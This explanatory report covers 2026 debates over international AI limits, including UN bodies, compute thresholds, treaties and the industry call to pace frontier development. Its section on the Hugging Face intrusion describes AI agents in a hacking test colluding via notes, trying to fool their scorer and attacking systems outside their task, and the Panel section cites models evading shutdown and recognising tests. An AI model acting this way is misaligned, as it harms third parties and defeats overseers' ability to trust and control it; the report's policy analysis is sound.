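# International limits on AI: the 2026 UN debates and the prospects for a US-China agreement to slow AI development

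## What is being asked for, and who could make it binding

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules or understandings between governments about how companies and states may build and use the most capable AI systems. They became a main subject of the yearly United Nations leaders' meeting in New York in September 2026. On 22 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on the leading AI countries to share information about the technology's risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, Reuters, 2026). The US president, Donald Trump, rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI in his speech that day, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, did not go to New York but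 met Trump in Washington two days later.

Many people in the debate think no limit on AI can work unless the United States and China both accept it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which limit is proposed and what would oblige a government to comply.

### Four different requests

At a press conference on 16 September, Guterres said that some of the people building AI want a pause and many want guardrails (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A guardrail is any rule or technical safeguard meant to keep AI within agreed limits, and it need not slow development. His distinction is useful, but the public argument contains four requests: to share information about risks, to set safety rules, to slow development, and to halt it.

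Sharing information would restrict a government the least. One side would tell the other when a model had done something dangerous, and both could keep building. Just before Xi's visit, Chinese and US officials were discussing a channel for such warnings, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. It might carry news of incidents like the one OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in July. OpenAI's own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

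Safety rules put conditions on how a company builds or releases a model. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord of this type, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A board committee is to oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary, and a company could meet all its conditions without slowing the training of its next model.

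Slowing development, or "pacing", means continuing the work at a slower rate so that safety research and oversight can keep up. The best-known proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants leading companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown, as Business Standard reported in *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. A slowdown is harder to define than a safety rule, because somebody has to decide what speed counts as slow and how to measure it. Guterres has also asked for "responsible pacing", and has warned that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

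The clearest example of a proposal to halt AI development is a bill that US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It also proposes a temporary pause on advanced AI, which would end once a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke either prohibition could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

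The Associated Press gave the bill little chance of passing (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Republicans controlled Congress at the time, but Democrats won both chambers in November. The bill was still in committee after the election, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto any successor.

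The positions taken in September are easier to understand if the four are kept separate. Trump told the Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". He refused international control and anything that might slow American companies, but his officials were discussing the channel with China that same week, and he signed the accord on safety rules a week after the speech. Guterres combined information-sharing, common safeguards and pacing in a single speech, so a government could agree with just one of the three and still describe itself as supportive.

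### Who can bind whom

A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to follow. The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, largely determines who can create such rules in the UN system.

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, mostly cannot make limits on AI binding. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter allow it to discuss almost any international question and make recommendations. It can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as the budget under Article 17, and set up new bodies. In 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI, which now has 40 members. But states would be legally free to ignore a resolution asking them to limit AI, even if all 193 had voted for it.

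The Security Council has 15 members and much stronger powers. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can order measures such as economic sanctions under Article 41. It has used these powers to make general rules as well as to deal with particular crises. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it required every state to adopt laws to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI is legally conceivable.

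Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it. The claim about Washington and Beijing is therefore legally true in the Council, though France, Russia and the United Kingdom hold the same power. But if all five let a resolution pass, the Council could extend a limit to the other 188 UN members, including those that had never agreed to it.

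A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they never took on its obligations. The leaders of more than 20 countries asked for binding AI safety measures just before the September debate. Those countries could conclude a treaty among themselves without the United States or China, but it would not bind those two, which lead the field.

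American membership would also face a hurdle at home. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. Democrats will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so neither party could approve a treaty alone. Presidents can make binding "executive agreements" with other governments without that vote, but only under powers that they already have or that Congress has granted.

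Finally, political statements, such as summit communiqués, declarations and accords, create no legal duty. The 20-country appeal for binding rules is itself a non-binding statement of this kind. Arnold & Porter point out that a company that breaks a public safety commitment may still face legal action for deceptive practices, or for misleading investors if its shares trade publicly. Governments rarely face anything comparable. When one breaks a political promise, the usual penalty is that the other side stops keeping its own.

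Even a binding international rule normally applies only to states. To bind OpenAI or a Chinese developer, each government would have to turn the rule into domestic law or use powers it already had. Such a law might resemble the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress that would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.

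### Frontier models, compute and chips

Most of these proposals concern "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term helped to frame the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, while the European Union's AI law relies on the category "general-purpose AI", as the literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes. The choice of term affects who has to comply. Which models count as frontier models also changes over time, because one that qualifies this year may be ordinary next year.

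A developer makes such a model by training it. The model contains a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training it works through trillions of fragments of text, predicts what comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is off. Each shift takes arithmetic. "Compute" is the processing power that does this arithmetic, and engineers count it in operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is:

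training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion fragments of text takes about 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. According to Landes, the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would apply above that threshold.

The number means more when one converts it into hardware. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second on paper, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A single H100 would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of them would need about a month. This is why frontier training happens in very large data centres, and why access to advanced chips matters so much. (The line is not especially high by current standards. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at around twice that figure.)

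Efforts to limit AI usually focus on chips because the other ingredients are harder to control. Anyone can copy code in seconds, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs. Chips have to be manufactured, sold and shipped, and very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of these, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A government can count chips, ask where they are, and block further sales.

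Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls don't limit American developers, who still buy as many chips as they can get, so a mutual slowdown would have to cover the chips in American data centres too. There are also serious allegations that the controls are being evaded. Lau and colleagues report claims that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China, and members of both parties in Congress now want stricter rules.

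Compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, which is what people actually worry about. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The alternative is to test ability directly. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the Trump administration has planned a voluntary framework in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) would use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Both sides can count chips, but Beijing would have little reason to trust a secret test run by an American intelligence agency.

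### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

In research, "superintelligence" refers to machines that do not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect far cleverer than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, according to an Associated Press story recounted in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*. People who warn that AI could escape human control have something close to this in mind. The Sanders-Casar definition sets a lower bar because it covers systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system capable of planning how to disempower humanity.

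Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. He told the General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their documents. For now the two names mean the same thing in law, because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which is broad enough to include an email spam filter (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*).

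The overlap could cause trouble in a negotiation. Tom's Guide pointed out in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that a reader of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" might not know whether it concerned today's chatbots or a hypothetical machine cleverer than any human. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with models that companies are training and selling now. A "ban on superintelligence" would leave most of those models alone under Bostrom's definition, but would outlaw the whole industry under the one in Trump's order.

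The American meaning may still change. Trump's order gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition but did not require him to publish it. Only Congress could write it into statute. Xi had not commented publicly on the new name by the time he left the September talks, and his interpreters kept using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

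## International rules and bodies for AI before September 2026

Governments had been agreeing on AI texts at the UN for two and a half years before Guterres's appeal in September 2026. Most of these texts passed easily because they required very little of anyone. The two attempts at binding law have faced more difficulty, and neither would limit the training of frontier models.

### The texts of 2024

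The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and calls on them to stop using systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, which the United States supported. It is mainly about helping poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. It also asks for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which seems to be a complaint about US export controls.

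Both resolutions passed without a vote and leave out military uses. They are General Assembly recommendations, so they are not binding. The United States and China could each support the other's draft partly because neither addressed how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it.

World leaders then adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on internet access, data and AI, at a UN summit on 22 September 2024. It isn't binding either, but member states agreed in it to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. They took most of another year to work out the details.

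### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution settled how both bodies would work.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, as the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* explains. Their job is to publish short briefs on particular subjects and a yearly report that summarizes existing research. The reports may inform policy but may not prescribe it. The mandate does not give the Panel power to inspect a laboratory, demand a company's test results or set a rule.

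The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will present a fuller report at the next one, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Dialogue can help governments find out where they agree, but it cannot make law, so nothing that delegates said or endorsed in Geneva legally binds any state or company.

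Many developing countries valued taking part in the talks for its own sake. UN trade officials have counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. When the Assembly created the two bodies, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and asked for their "full inclusion" in shaping the rules. The UN's summary of that meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, also reports that the European Union welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN still mattered.

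That consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Panel. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, issued when they were appointed, Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 applicants and nominees. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

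The United States requested a recorded vote on the list, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without one. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member's links to state institutions. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

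The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so she was probably objecting to the UN becoming the place where AI rules might later be written. Washington might still accept the same rules in an agreement with Beijing.

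China's vote for the Panel's 40 scientists placed no limit on Chinese developers. Nor did it mean giving the UN the leading role, since Beijing has also been promoting a separate AI organisation. China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, the theme of China's own 2024 resolution, as a "core issue".

### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They reviewed published research, company documents and public data, but ran no experiments of their own. The report describes what they broadly agreed on, though no member had to endorse every point.

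The Panel is fairly enthusiastic about narrow uses of AI. One system has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It worked because clinics could already treat the people it identified. The Panel makes the same point about schools and farms, where access to a tool does little without trained people and working institutions.

The Panel's central warning is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to test or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish has been doubling every four to seven months, according to one study the Panel cites. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.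 Tests also become less useful over time, because models reach near-perfect scores on some, may have been trained on the answers to others, and increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The Panel reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. It also reported that American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and everyone else produced 13. A limit that both countries accepted would therefore cover most of the industry.

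But the supply chain is less concentrated in the United States and China than model development is. ASML, in the Netherlands, and TSMC, in Taiwan, each hold 80% or more of the world market for their step in making advanced chips. Their governments might be able to make training harder or easier, though they can't tell OpenAI what to train.

The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that the risk of losing control of AI "grows significantly" as AI agents get more freedom to act. An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The panel's argument is roughly that developers rely on tests to find out whether a model is safe, but a model that can tell it is being tested, and can mislead people, may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. No reliable method exists for detecting this, so a good test result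 is weak evidence that the model will behave well in use. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The Panel's second reason for worry is that AI increasingly helps to build AI. Developers reportedly use it to write 75% of their new code. On one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour tasks. The Panel notes that these results were already out of date and treats them as a minimum. Some forecasters expect this feedback to speed up progress and make AI even harder to control.

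The report doesn't estimate how likely a loss of control is or when it might happen. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said that science currently cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. This is a weaker claim than a prediction of catastrophe and much easier to defend. The laboratory evidence is also clearly limited because researchers often build such experiments to provoke bad behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in later that month was harder to dismiss on those grounds because it affected real systems.

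The Panel gave no confident answer on several other questions. It couldn't say whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to economy-wide growth. It found no clear pattern in jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel concluded that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that nobody yet knows how large the resulting risk is.

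The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, but found little evidence about what they achieve in practice. Its report takes no position on whether governments should slow or pause AI development, though it suggests that coordinated international action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom. The report does not cover military AI because resolution 79/325 restricts both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian matters.

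The Panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to act sensibly, but it may arrive too late. At the launch, Guterres drew the political conclusion that the Panel could not, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the Panel's report for presenting a consensus when its mandate was to document disagreement too. They also pointed out that the Panel warns against trusting developers' tests of their own products but relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or publish the members' individual interests.

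The complaint about hidden disagreement seems fair, and it matters because a government that dislikes the conclusions can't tell how many members agreed with them.

Their worry about interference from states looks weaker. They compare the Panel with the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line, and ask whether something similar happens with the Panel. The report states that the Panel had full discretion over its content, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government.

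### The call for red lines

Both of the Panel's co-chairs had already gone further as individuals by backing the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate who now chairs the Panel with Bengio, launched it in a speech at the General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Bengio signed it, as did more than 200 other prominent people, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies.

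The short text urges governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is something that no AI system may do, or that nobody may use AI for, whatever the benefits. The call leaves governments to choose the lines, though the organisers give examples such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human control. Leaving the choice open made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

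The call is not binding, since private citizens can't impose obligations on states. The 20-country appeal of September 2026 has a similar aim, but the campaign's deadline is less than four weeks away.

### Two attempts at binding law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. China did not take part in the negotiations.

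States that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can choose to apply the convention's rules or take its own measures.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore probably do little to restrict a company training a dangerous model.

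The convention and its duties take effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By its first anniversary, in September 2025, none had done so.

The talks on autonomous weapons started much earlier and deal with a narrower subject. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit or when. Not all of them use AI, and a remotely piloted drone doesn't count if a person decides whether to fire.

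The laws of war already require an army that uses such a weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. For 13 years, states have been discussing specific prohibitions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

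Supporters of a ban had some reason for optimism before the treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference start formal talks on a binding text, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

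The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to diplomats cited by InfoCom, a Greek news site. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

They agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend what legal status it should have. A binding protocol remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. For now, the outcome commits governments to more talks but adds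 no limits on weapons beyond the existing laws of war.

Countries other than the United States and China also influenced the Geneva talks. Russia did at least as much as the United States to hold them up, and Israel also opposed the proposal. Khaama Press did not name China among the opponents. Trump and Xi reached their own understanding on military AI that same month, but it could not have removed Russia's veto in Geneva.

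Some observers and former military officers think the supporters should prepare to negotiate outside the UN framework, where nobody would have a veto. Groups of willing states have done this before, concluding treaties that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

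## The call from AI developers to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, some people who build frontier models began asking governments to help slow development. If a company slowed down alone, its rivals would gain on it, and an agreement among them to slow down together might break American competition law.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and this changed the mood more than any other event.

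According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each task required an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They also found that they could leave each other notes in a shared storage system, which became an improvised message board.

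About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the hidden answers, but assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

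OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. By 11 July, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part in the attack two days later, after Hugging Face had reported a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several missed warnings.

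METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report and set the dates the investigation covered, a restriction also noted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The numbers are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's own account agrees on the main events.

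OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would pace its models' capabilities when safety required it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### What the open letter requested

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names on the statement.

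The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI doing the research that produces the next AI. The signatories wanted these tools to be available in case governments and companies needed them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter doesn't specify the tools, how much development should slow, or who would decide.

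The letter's signatories matter more than its text. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, along with its co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, according to Willison and Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not bind their employers, though Amodei's signature is about as close to a company endorsement as an individual's can be.

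The intrusion explains the letter's timing better than its content. The signatories were mainly worried that competition would push companies into automating AI research before anyone could control the results. Some had wanted government action earlier. In June, Anthropic proposed compulsory outside testing and an agency with the power to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported.

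### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) turned the letter's general request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, and he said that similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

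He writes only that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", which fits the UN panel's mixed findings on AI research agents. AI that designs its successor without human developers would be a much bigger change than AI that speeds up their work, and the available evidence doesn't show how close it is.

Amodei's most alarming worry is that within the next 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast. The objection is fair, because OpenAI's agents were operating with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability, and their behaviour there is weak evidence of how quickly such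 agents will become more powerful. But the test does show that they could cooperate on an attack nobody wanted, which would once have sounded like the most far-fetched part of Amodei's scenario.

He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it would waste time because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the day. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and test ways to prevent them. Companies would keep training models in the meantime.

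His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as METR, the kind of permanent access its employees have. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of competitors.

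The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei says some of this would need government support for legal reasons.

The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. Amodei considers a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He doesn't insist on the order of the steps, and thinks some may be much harder than others.

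### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wants the United States to slow AI development while staying ahead of China. He supports export controls against China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again asks Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls".

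He answers the apparent contradiction by arguing that a country can safely slow down only if it is ahead. A large lead, he says, gives democracies "breathing room". He had made the underlying argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, saying that if the two countries are level at every stage, both have a rational reason not to slow down.

Amodei's argument makes sense, but the American lead may be too small to allow the delay he wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, China would catch up after 12 to 14 months, and by then the Americans would have delayed their own progress by six or seven months. Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, which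 on these assumptions would be possible only if China slowed down too.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would keep up their current pace if American ones slowed down. They save time by following American companies, for instance by learning from the output of American models and adopting proven methods. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. Limits on compute or on automated research would therefore shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer safety tests would roughly preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy, though it wouldn't slow the underlying progress. Nobody has tried any of this, so the estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without falling behind.

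A negotiated slowdown is harder to reconcile with keeping a lead. The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of two rivals who each choose whether to race. It places Amodei's essay in the case where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of losing control of AI, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. (Chips presumably influence the size of the gap, which is one of the model's inputs, so the result hardly proves export controls useless.)

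The value of the lead is also open to doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. If AI becomes powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries, and may escape human control, being ahead doesn't guarantee that Washington would control it.

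Amodei's two aims are therefore compatible if the United States slows down alone for some months. A slowdown of a year or more would need China's agreement, and China would be agreeing to stay in second place. Chinese state media attacked the essay on roughly those grounds. The United States might have to offer concessions on chips, unless Chinese leaders came to fear advanced AI enough to slow down for their own sake.

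### Support from rivals, and the charge of self-interest

Other company heads quickly backed Amodei. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised to let independent evaluators into the company, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the three men endorsed "variations" of the proposal, which falls short of an agreement on how fast companies may go. Within days, Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown.

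Critics noted that the proposal might benefit the companies making it. Il Foglio describes it as a way to raise rivals' costs, because a rule that Anthropic already follows burdens only Anthropic until the state imposes it on everyone else. The newspaper borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competitors. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei plays both roles.

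The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* expects heavy regulation to crush new companies that can't afford to comply. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the whole scheme as a network of Anthropic's friends. It points out that the company had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

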